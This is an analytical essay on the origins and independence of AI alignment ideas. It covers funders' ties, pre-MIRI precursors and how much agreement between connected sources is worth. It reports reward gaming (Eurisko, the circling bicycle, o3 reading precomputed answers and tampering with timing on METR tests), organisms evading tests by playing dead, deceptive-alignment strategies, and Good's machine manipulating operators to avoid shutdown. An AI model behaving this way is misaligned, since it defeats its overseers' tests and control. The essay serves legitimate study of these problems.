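Open Philanthropy recommended *Concrete Problems* the week it came out and disclosed that four of its six authors were "friends and technical advisors" of the organisation. It didn't name them, but they were almost certainly Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, whom it identified as its technical advisers when it explained the first MIRI grant. Open Philanthropy would soon dominate funding for their subject, but a list of grants wouldn't show that they advised it.

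Open Philanthropy disclosed closer ties on its page about the OpenAI grant. By March 2017 Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. As part of the grant arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy had consulted its technical advisers about the grant but did not specify whether they included Amodei and Christiano.

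People who share a house can exchange ideas without leaving any record, so the lack of citations between them proves very little. But the disclosure describes their circumstances in 2017 and doesn't show where anyone lived when Amodei and his co-authors were writing. Karnofsky was also not an author of any of the three documents.

Amodei was helping to distribute grant money before 2016. He sat on the panel that reviewed applications to FLI's programme, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). He argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten went through, and four eventually received grants. Open Philanthropy chose not to name the projects, so outsiders cannot tell whether he had any part in the decisions about Christiano and Steinhardt, his future co-authors. Either way,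 he had at least as much influence on a funder's choices as it had on his.

### What Open Philanthropy thought of MIRI

Open Philanthropy published a long and rather unflattering assessment of MIRI along with its first grant to the organization. If it had simply shared MIRI's views, its advisers would have had another source of pressure to agree with Yudkowsky.

MIRI submitted five results it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four were about "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Two of the four advisers reviewed each of the written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about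 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but settled on $500,000 for one year and said it had strong reservations. In 2016 it also gave Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years, which is a little more than twice MIRI's grant per year.

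MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. That is a fair warning about difficult theoretical work, but it also makes the research hard for anyone else to evaluate. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI, which Open Philanthropy thought might reflect his deeper understanding of the problem. He had also collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff partly to avoid a conflict of interest.

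The same assessment is much more favourable about MIRI's earlier role. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing in depth about the "value alignment problem" by 2001, when very few other people were paying attention. It reported that its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed MIRI deserved some money for this. Most of the people who wrote *Concrete Problems* were therefore advising an organisation that openly acknowledged a debt to MIRI for posing the general problem, but doubted MIRI's attempts to solve it. *Concrete Problems* is consistent with that view, since it raises MIRI's concern about badly specified goals but uses almost none of its mathematics.

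### Choosing people who already agree

Suppose 20 of 100 researchers consider a certain difficulty serious, and a funder supports ten of those 20 and nobody else. Anyone who reads only the funded work will find ten people who agree, even though four in five researchers disagree with them. The funder's choices make their view look more common than it is, without having changed anybody's mind.

Open Philanthropy did look for shared values. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", and it was highly confident that Liang shared its interests and values. But it funded Liang even though they disagreed about which research problems were most important. It also gave "intellectual diversity" as one reason for supporting MIRI, since MIRI was unusually pessimistic and might notice ways standard approaches could go wrong.

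Given the dates, Open Philanthropy's grants are unlikely to have determined who wrote *Concrete Problems*. Google employed three of its six authors and presumably paid for much of the work. Open Philanthropy also described the paper as a release by Google Research, in collaboration with scientists elsewhere. Schulman worked at OpenAI, which got its grant nine months after the paper came out. Karnofsky may well have chosen Amodei and Steinhardt as advisers partly because he liked their views, which he had known since at least 2013. That could explain why Open Philanthropy was so enthusiastic about the paper, but not why they wrote it.

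FLI's programme did come early enough. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) describes Christiano's winning proposal, "Counterfactual Human Oversight", which aimed to base a system's behaviour on what a human operator would have done if involved. One obstacle he named was how to let people supervise work too complex for them to reason about unaided, which is close to scalable oversight and to the subject of the ELK report. He wrote the proposal before FLI chose it, so the grant did not give him the idea, though it may have helped him keep working on it.

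MIRI's own project seems to have included the other half of the ELK problem. An abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* that closely matches MIRI's research proposes first steps on "ontology identification". One small programme therefore supported two lines of work that Christiano, Cotra and Xu combined six years later. Christiano had already been writing papers with MIRI's researchers for two years, so the programme probably did not create the connection.

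FLI also chose people with no obvious connection to MIRI. It recommended $200,000 for Daniel Weld, an established computer scientist who had written about harmful planning programs with Etzioni in 1994. According to an abstract that matches his project, planning systems cannot "distinguish between good and bad side effects" of their actions. Side effects are the concrete problem that a list without MIRI was most likely to lack, yet by 2015 Weld, who already had his own interest in the subject, was proposing to study them. He wrote his proposal in response to a call for research on AI safety, but no such call had prompted his 1994 paper.

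*Risks from Learned Optimization* followed two stages of selection, in which Open Philanthropy chose to support MIRI and MIRI chose its interns and summer fellows. Open Philanthropy's October 2017 grant was general support covering about half of MIRI's budget, so some of it probably helped pay for the summer of 2018, when Hubinger had the idea for the paper. The grant that specifically mentions internships came too late for that, but it may have supported the writing. MIRI had good reason to pick young researchers who already took its concerns seriously, so their agreement with MIRI about those concerns is less surprising.

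### Rewarding agreement

People who hope for a grant may also emphasise what they think the funder wants to hear. They can do this before any money arrives, so a late grant doesn't rule it out. Steinhardt's group received its first large grant three and a half years after *Concrete Problems*. ARC received its first three months after the ELK report, soon enough that the authors could have had a grant in mind while writing. But Christiano had been advising Open Philanthropy for more than five years, and it already knew what he thought.

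In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's research agenda had little promise, so a researcher who wanted to please this funder would have done much better to agree that advanced AI could be very dangerous than to endorse that agenda. Any pressure from Open Philanthropy would therefore have pushed researchers towards MIRI's general concern and away from the specific problems on its agenda.

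After June 2016 researchers also had a financial reason to agree with *Concrete Problems* itself. Open Philanthropy recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what sorts of research it would be "most excited to fund". Its plan for Liang's grant made renewal depend partly on what its technical advisers thought of his work, and the four known advisers had all co-written the paper. So later researchers who listed robustness or reward hacking among their problems may have been responding to the money as well as to the evidence. For example, Steinhardt's 2019 grant explicitly covered robustness, and two years later he co-wrote a new list of problems that began with it. His interest clearly came before the money, though, because he had been working on robustness with Liang before 2016.

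Open Philanthropy noticed a related problem in FLI's programme. By 2017 it had become more worried about proposals that nominally address AI safety while the researchers continue with work they would have done anyway. In such cases, researchers adopt the funder's terms without much change in what they study or believe. Shared terms are therefore a poor guide to shared conclusions, and the money has reduced independence less than a list of project titles would suggest.

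Open Philanthropy's later support for MIRI does not look like a reward for agreement. It increased MIRI's funding in 2017 mainly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", its newest approach to logical uncertainty. Even then, Open Philanthropy reported that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research.

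MIRI itself had more opportunity to reward Hubinger. It supported the work behind *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and he later took a job there. A student who wanted that job would have had a good reason to write about a problem Yudkowsky had raised. There is no evidence that Hubinger thought this way. The paper also called the existing framework for the problem potentially misleading, which someone trying to please the framework's inventor would be unlikely to do.

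### Bringing grantees together

Funders often introduce the people they support, and Open Philanthropy did this deliberately. It planned to improve connections between OpenAI and groups concerned with AI risk, naming FHI. It also hoped that discussions between Liang and its advisers and other grantees would help them to "move toward resolving our disagreements over time". This is the plainest statement in these records that a funder wanted opinions to converge. Open Philanthropy did not assume that Liang would be the one to change his mind, since he had already persuaded Dewey that a line of research was likely to be useful, despite Dewey's doubts. But if two people settle a disagreement by talking, their later agreement is no longer independent, whichever of them was right.

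Both plans date from 2017, too late to affect *Concrete Problems*. The Puerto Rico conference was earlier, and its 79 participants were few enough for most of them to meet. Steinhardt used money from FLI's programme to run a workshop at a large machine-learning conference in 2016, but the workshop took place in the same month the paper came out.

The review of MIRI's papers probably brought the two groups into closer contact than either event. Two of the papers date from April 2016 and the grant from August, so at least some of the reviewing happened within a few months of the release of *Concrete Problems*. The four advisers read MIRI's work, then spent a day discussing it with Open Philanthropy's staff. Scott Garrabrant, later a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had co-written two of the papers they assessed. People connected with two of the three documents therefore knew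 one another's research well before the second came out. However, the advisers mostly came away unconvinced.

The ELK report is the most likely case of a funder connecting co-authors. ARC had no grant from Open Philanthropy when it published the report, but Open Philanthropy was paying Cotra's salary, and Christiano had advised it since the year she joined. They might have met anyway, since both had studied at Berkeley, but her job gave her a reason to learn his views in detail.

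## The same difficulties stated before MIRI existed

Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and co-founded MIRI in 2000, so anyone who described an alignment difficulty in 1960 or 1975 cannot have got it from him. Such a text shows that the idea would have existed without him, although it doesn't show where a later author got it.

### Wiener on machines that learn

In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener lectured in Chicago on machines that learn, and *Science* published a version the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes programs that played checkers by weighting features of a position, such as the number of pieces. Between games, a program adjusted the weights to fit its record of wins and losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the full control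 of their makers.

He then imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its programmers couldn't train it on real wars, because enough experience "would probably see humanity already wiped out", and the techniques of war would have changed by then. They would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival.

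That example contains three of the difficulties on the lethalities list. Developers cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone, what a system learns in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones, and the score may leave out what people care about. Wiener wrote most about the last difficulty. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a fast machine once it has started, they need to be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want.

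Wiener also anticipated part of the problem of oversight. In his example, a factory that maximises output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but whose bodies don't tell them what position they are in. Being able to turn a machine off is little help if you don't know when to do it. He added that automation tends to keep operators from understanding a machine's "real tactical intentions". In a passage from 1964 that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he worried about having to put the right questions to a machine in advance without fully understanding how it would answer them. This is a loose precursor of the ELK problem, though Wiener worried more about asking the wrong question than about getting a dishonest answer.

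Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", which is close to Yudkowsky's point 23 about resistance to correction. In *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong user was struck by how much the article had in common with discussions on the forum. But Wiener's remarks take up only a few pages. He gave no method for checking a machine's purpose, and most of his examples concern machines that do exactly what people told them.

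### Good and the off switch

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked under Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In an essay usually dated to 1965, Good (1966) argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this often leave out the condition about docility. They also leave out the essay's first sentence, in which Good said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good knew that control was a problem, but he hoped the machine would help solve it. This hope is somewhat circular, since only a machine already under control could be trusted to give the instructions.

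Three years earlier, Good (1962) had observed that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead. This avoids the machine's reluctance to be replaced, but leaves people with a selfish machine that keeps improving.

Good gave his fullest account of the control problem in 1970. In a 1951 remark quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing had already mentioned keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Good explained why this might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its critics ridiculed or imprisoned. He concluded that people should pay attention to the machine's motivation.

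The 1970 passage appears in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk that Muehlhauser (2012) compiled in *AI Risk & Opportunity* while he was running MIRI. He hoped it would reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and thought it would help people estimate how often others reach conclusions about AI risk independently. The table below gives four more of his entries, each with the closest point on Yudkowsky's 2022 list.

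| Year | Author | Idea | Nearest lethality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Jack Williamson, in a story | Machines that must serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists | 24 |
| 1966 | Cade | A nation that lets a superior machine lead it could dominate the world, so somebody will build one sooner or later | 4 |
| 1977 | Thomas J. Ryan, in a novel | A program that seeks resources and its own survival fakes its death and gains power in secret | 14 |
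| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | Locking up a superintelligence will not work, because it would think of advice that led its keepers to free it | 36 |

Two of the four are works of fiction, so they did not need an argument that the events were likely. The writers were also not all independent of one another, since Good had worked with Turing and Vinge quoted Good.

### Rewards and measures

In the mid-1970s, three authors who were not writing about AI described what happens when people are rewarded for the wrong thing. The clearest case of a misstated objective is in the management scholar Steven Kerr's 1975 article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. Kerr gave the example of orphanages. Society hopes they will place children in good homes, but their budgets and the director's prestige may depend on how many children live there. This gives the director a reason to make adoption difficult.

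Writing about monetary policy in the same year, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. For example, people might spend more whenever a certain type of bank deposit grows. If the central bank restricts those deposits, people may move their money into something else and spend just as much. The deposits were a good indicator until the bank acted on them. Goodhart's warning is more specific than Kerr's complaint, because it applies even when the measure was good at the start.

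Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued in 1976 that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to falsify it, and the more it distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. In one of his cases, a school system in Texarkana paid private contractors according to pupils' test scores, and the contractors taught the children the answers.

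Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell worked in different fields and drew on different evidence, so their agreement is a good reason to think that gaming is a general problem. The implications for machines are less clear, because the contractors knew what a test was for and chose to cheat, while a program can score well in an unwanted way without understanding that anybody wanted anything else.

### Programs that gamed their scores

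Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did something similar in the early 1980s. It invented rules of thumb and rated each by how useful it had been. *Examples of AI’s behaving badly* includes Eurisko's rules that claimed credit for other rules' work. Lenat reported in 1983 that one new rule had quickly earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't simply add a safeguard, because the rules had access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard in it, so they put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

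The rule interfered with the record that determined its rating, which makes this case closer to the "wireheading" in *Concrete Problems* than anything in Kerr or Campbell. In 1998, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to find gentle ways to stop a landing aircraft exploited an arithmetic error. It applied forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero, and it got a perfect score.

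At least one early case is unreliable. In a popular story, researchers trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs and later discovered that it had learned to tell the time of day instead. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this probably never happened. A commenter on *Machine learning and unintended consequences* traced the story in print to a 1992 essay, which already called it a legend. The story is therefore not evidence of how neural networks behave, but it does show that whoever made it up understood, by 1992, that a system can learn the wrong feature from unrepresentative data.

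### The bicycle that went in circles

In Copenhagen, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At each step, the program chose how to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. An untrained program almost never reaches a distant goal by accident, so a reward for arriving teaches it very little. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore gave it extra rewards along the way, a method called shaping.

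In their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and was not punished on the rest. Riding in circles of that size is also stable on a bicycle.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrated the problem with a rider who loses 1 point for every step, gains 3 for each step towards the goal and gains 100 for reaching it. A step towards the goal therefore earns 2 points overall, and a step away loses 1. If the goal is ten steps away, riding straight there earns 120 points and ends the ride. Going one step forward and one step back earns only 1 point, but the rider can repeat this forever, and after 240 steps will have earned as much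 as on the direct route.

The better behaviour depends on how much weight the program gives to later rewards. If rewards at each step count for 1% less than at the one before, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and the direct route about 110, so the program should ride to the goal. If the reduction is only 0.1%, the figures are about 501 and 119, so it should go back and forth forever. A program that gives later rewards more weight is therefore more likely to exploit the mistake.

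Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to prevent this. Give every position *s* a score Φ(*s*), for example one that rises as the bicycle gets closer to the goal. For a move from *s* to *s*′, the extra reward should be

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the factor by which the program discounts each later step. If there is no discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is just the change in score. A rider who returns to the same place has lost as much as it gained. In the example, a step away would now cost an additional 3 points, so each forward-and-back pair would lose 2 points instead of earning 1. Ng and his co-authors proved that extra rewards of this form never change which behaviour is best.

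They described such failures as well-known "bugs". In another case, David Andre and Astro Teller had rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes a similar warning, apparently from Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook, that an agent rewarded for subgoals may achieve them without achieving the real goal. So before MIRI existed, machine-learning researchers knew that agents could game their rewards, and they had a mathematical solution for one type of reward gaming.

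But the solution only keeps the hints from spoiling the original reward, and it assumes that reward is right. If the designers want the bicycle to stay off a flowerbed but forget to include this in the reward, the best route may go through the flowers, and well-designed hints will help the program find it sooner. No theorem about shaping can correct this kind of mistake, which is the kind Wiener worried about.

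Later accounts differ on what the bicycle did. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes it circling the goal, while *Examples of AI's behaving badly* describes it making tiny circles near the start. The difficulty is the same in each version.

### Deceptive alignment

Ryan's 1977 novel is the earliest precursor of deceptive alignment in Muehlhauser's timeline. Its program fakes its death to stay safe while it becomes stronger, which is roughly Bostrom's treacherous turn but does not involve training. Hubinger's group described a model that behaves well because its developers would otherwise alter its goals, which is not why Ryan's program deceives people.

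Game theorists came closer to that reasoning in 1982, when David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson studied two players who meet a fixed number of times and can cooperate or cheat in each round. If one player thinks there is even a small chance that the other is someone who returns cooperation, a selfish player may do best to imitate such a person for most of the game and cheat near the end. The robot in the 2019 paper, which goes to the wrong corner until training can no longer change it, follows much the same strategy. The main difference is that a selfish player who cheats too early loses the opponent's trust, whereas the robot would lose its goal.

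Charles Ofria also produced an accidental demonstration while studying simulated organisms that copy themselves. Muehlhauser dates it to about twenty years before his own blog post on the subject, but it may not have happened before 2000. Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" by not copying themselves at all. According to *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2018), Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to match those of the main environment, and the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them got through the test.

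Selection removed the organisms that copied quickly while Ofria was measuring, and none of them planned anything. This shows that a system can behave differently under test without having a goal, which if anything makes the behaviour easier to produce than Hubinger's three conditions suggest. But it is not an early version of his group's explanation, in which the system understands the test and has the goal of surviving it.

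### Ontology identification

Muehlhauser's timeline includes no precursor to ontology identification, and the ELK report identifies nothing earlier than de Blanc's 2011 paper. This is only weak evidence that nobody had described the problem before then. Muehlhauser called his timeline incomplete, ended it in 1993 and included only ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. Someone who encountered the problem while working on databases or robot vision would have had no reason to mention catastrophe, and nobody seems to have searched the literature in those fields for it.

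Philosophers had discussed a similar problem. In 1960, the same year as Wiener's article, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "a stage in the life of a rabbit" or "some attached parts of a rabbit". Quine argued that the linguist could build several complete translations of the language, each consistent with everything the speaker ever said or did. The two reporters in the vault example are comparable because both fit all the training data.

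Quine drew a more radical conclusion, that there may be no fact about which translation is right. The ELK report's narrow version of the problem avoids this, because a thief either took the diamond or didn't, however the AI describes it. Quine anticipated at most half of the problem, since he had no machine in mind and the linguist's speaker was not trying to please anyone.

The idea of a trained system acquiring its own goal also predates MIRI. Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that genes build brains which then make their own decisions, and that people can rebel against their genes. In a note to the 1989 edition, he gave contraception as an everyday example of such rebellion. Yudkowsky and later Hubinger's group used the same comparison with evolution, though Dawkins was not warning about AI.

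### Yudkowsky's own sources

In 2022 someone in the discussion of Hubinger's reply objected that the remark about the null string did not fit Yudkowsky's autobiographical essays. Yudkowsky changed it to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs". He explained that he had received plenty of ordinary evidence, including other people's observations. He also named five writers who could be said to have told him the subject was important: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the science writer Ed Regis, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and the philosopher Max More. But he said they had not argued him out of anything.

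At least one of the five had also written about particular difficulties. Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's account of the ultraintelligent machine and argues that confining one would not work. Burden notes that Vinge also mentioned the "physical extinction of the human race" as a possible result. If Yudkowsky read the essay, he saw an early version of point 36 and encountered Good's ideas indirectly. Moravec accepted in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence but thought people had to build them anyway, partly as protection against viruses and asteroids. Yudkowsky's later advice cannot have come from Moravec's position.

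Other influences may have come from the extropians mailing list, which people interested in radical technology had used since 1991. Muehlhauser wrote that members proposed many ideas there that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others later developed in public. He believed the discussions from before 1998 were private, but Wei Dai found that the surviving archive also included messages from 1996 and 1997, and put a copy online. Anyone could search it for the first mention of a particular difficulty, although the earliest years would still be missing.

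In the autobiographical essays he published in 2008, Yudkowsky recalled having believed for years that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. Burden reports that Yudkowsky's institute at first hoped to build advanced AI itself, and that he now considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. This history is a problem for both sides. He took years to abandon his original view, so he did not simply deduce the danger from nothing. But he didn't just copy it from Vinge or Good either, since he had the chance to believe them and at first did not.

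Yudkowsky was not the first to describe misstated goals, the gaming of measures, the failure of off switches or the danger of learning by trial and error. He has a much stronger claim to have been first with ontology identification and trained systems with goals of their own. The oldest known accounts of either as a problem for machines are by him or by people who worked for his institute or wrote on his mailing list.

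The old texts also show that publishing a difficulty is not enough to get people to work on it. In 1970 Good wrote that somebody should start an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. Nobody seems to have founded a lasting organisation to do this until Yudkowsky and his colleagues did in 2000.

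## What agreement between connected sources is worth

On some difficulties, such as trained systems acquiring goals of their own, most of the people known to agree had read one another's work. Their agreement is still evidence, but it is weaker than if the same number of people had reached the same view independently.

### How copying weakens agreement

Suppose each of three sources asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One source's assertion is then four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so a listener should multiply the odds on the claim by four, the likelihood ratio. A listener who started at even odds should now think the claim 80% likely.

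If the sources are independent, all three assert a true claim with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 and a false one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The ratio is 0.512 / 0.008 = 64. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all three are repeating one source. The probabilities that all three assert the claim become

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.512 = 0.5408 if it is true

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.0272 if it is false

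and the ratio falls to about 20. The same working gives the other rows of the table.

| Chance that all three repeat one source | All three assert a true claim | All three assert a false claim | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.541 | 0.027 | about 20 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.656 | 0.104 | about 6 | 86% |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |

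A small chance of copying weakens the evidence from agreement so much because independent sources seldom all make the same mistake. In the second row, the one case in ten where the sources copied accounts for about three-quarters of the probability that they all make the same mistake.

Adding more sources that agree can weaken the evidence. With the same 10% chance of copying, ten sources that all assert the claim give a ratio of about 9, less than half the ratio for three. Ten independent sources would all assert a true claim only about 11% of the time, so perfect agreement among ten is a sign of copying.

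These probabilities are made up, and nobody has measured how often alignment researchers assert difficulties that turn out to be false. Real sources are also rarely either entirely copied or entirely independent.

### Followers and common causes

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson should side with the more numerous group of experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower's agreement multiplies the guru's own likelihood ratio by a second ratio, the probability that she agrees with him when he is right over the probability that she agrees when he is wrong. A blind follower agrees in both cases, so the second ratio is 1 and she adds nothing. The same is true of someone who agrees 40% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

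People who have never met can also make the same mistakes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that keeping voters apart does not make their judgements independent in this sense, because they may still share evidence, concepts and methods. If the shared evidence points the right way in 80% of cases and misleads people in the rest, even an enormous group will be wrong about 20% of the time. Their earlier paper, *Independent opinions?* (2013), distinguishes four kinds of independence and argues that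 which one applies depends on how people influence one another and what evidence they share.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an extreme example in which millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and nobody misapplies. Their unanimous verdict is worth no more than one person's, even if each discovered the method alone. Writers on alignment may have a milder version of this problem. Until recently none of them could observe a very capable AI system, and many reasoned from human evolution instead. If evolution is a poor guide to how training works, the comparison could have misled even people who had never heard of MIRI.

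Philosophers disagree about how much to discount a follower's agreement. *When experts disagree* (2006) rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and offers a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a person can depend on a source and still exercise judgement, for example by checking a copied answer. Goldman had already allowed for something similar, since he thought a follower's agreement counts if she considers objections the leader missed and finds that they fail.

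Barnett illustrates this with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answers but has a 50% chance of noticing and correcting any mistake. Suppose that Beth's answer alone has a likelihood ratio of 4, and that Chad never changes a correct answer. He will always agree with her when she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the ratio to 8. Blind copying would have left it at 4, and an equally reliable answer that he worked out independently would have raised it to 16. If Chad appears to check the answers but would never change one, his agreement adds no evidence. Barnett's general test is whether an onlooker could have predicted the agreement.

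### Christiano as a critic of MIRI

To calculate how much Christiano's agreement is worth as evidence, we would need to know how often he accepts the difficulties MIRI describes when they are real and how often when they are not. Nobody knows either rate, because most of the difficulties concern systems that don't exist yet. It is still reasonable to think his agreement is worth more than a blind follower's. On ideas he first met through MIRI, it is probably worth less than the agreement of an equally able person who reached them alone.

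Christiano does fairly well on Barnett's test. An onlooker in 2018 who knew that MIRI cared about ontology identification could not have been sure that Christiano would come to care about it too, because he had rejected so many of MIRI's other views. He would also count as autonomous under Wright's (2024) account in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, which allows an autonomous expert to be persuaded by a colleague's reasons as long as she assesses them herself and doesn't accept the conclusion just because the colleague does.

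However, a record of disagreement does not by itself make someone's agreement more valuable. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. He disagrees with her one time in six, but his answers add nothing to hers because the roll doesn't depend on whether she is right. Christiano's dissent makes his agreement more valuable only if he is more likely to reject MIRI's bad ideas than its good ones.

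His published reasons are the best evidence that he does. In the ELK report, he and his co-authors assumed perfect labels and found that the problem of the dishonest reporter remained. If that assumption had removed the problem, they would have had good grounds for dropping it.

Wright also thinks that autonomy is worth little among people who all think alike. Ten identical experts who decide separately are in effect checking the same evidence ten times. Christiano came from learning theory and had trained language models at OpenAI, while most of MIRI's researchers worked on logic and decision theory, so he was more likely to notice a mistake that they would all have missed.

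Anyone who uses Christiano's judgement as evidence also has to count the parts that are inconvenient for MIRI. If his choice to work on ontology identification is evidence that the difficulty is real, his doubts about a sudden jump in ability are evidence against the difficulties that depend on such a jump.

### Where an idea comes from and whether it is true

August Kekulé said in 1890 that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring for other reasons. For instance, if benzene's six carbon atoms are equivalent, replacing any one hydrogen atom with chlorine should always give the same substance, and it does. The structure was not wrong because it came from a dream, which is a much worse source than Yudkowsky. An alignment problem can likewise be real even if other lists took it from him.

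In the same way, discovering that several authors got a difficulty from Yudkowsky removes some of the support for it but isn't evidence against it. In the table, even complete copying leaves the listener at 80%, the same as a single source would. Dependence would be evidence against a difficulty only in special circumstances, such as when many capable outsiders had looked for the problem and failed to find it. Before 2016, few machine-learning researchers were looking for problems of this kind.

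A good test can replace agreement as evidence, but the people who run tests may be biased too. Goldman cites a review of published studies on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. So it matters who ran a test of an alignment difficulty and who paid for it.

### Two tests of reward hacking

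METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do, tested a version of OpenAI's model o3 before its release. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a set of tasks called HCAST and more than 43 times as often (30% or more) on another set, RE-Bench. METR suggested that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder.

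In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. Researchers then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, which makes it hard to blame the cheating on a misunderstanding.

METR also tried different instructions on a single RE-Bench task, with 20 runs of each. With the original wording, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs. It did so in 19 when told to use only methods the designer probably intended, in 16 when told not to cheat, and in 14 when told not to reward hack. It also planned to cheat in 14 runs when told that its work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether any of the instructions made a difference, but o3 still planned to cheat in most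 runs with each of them.

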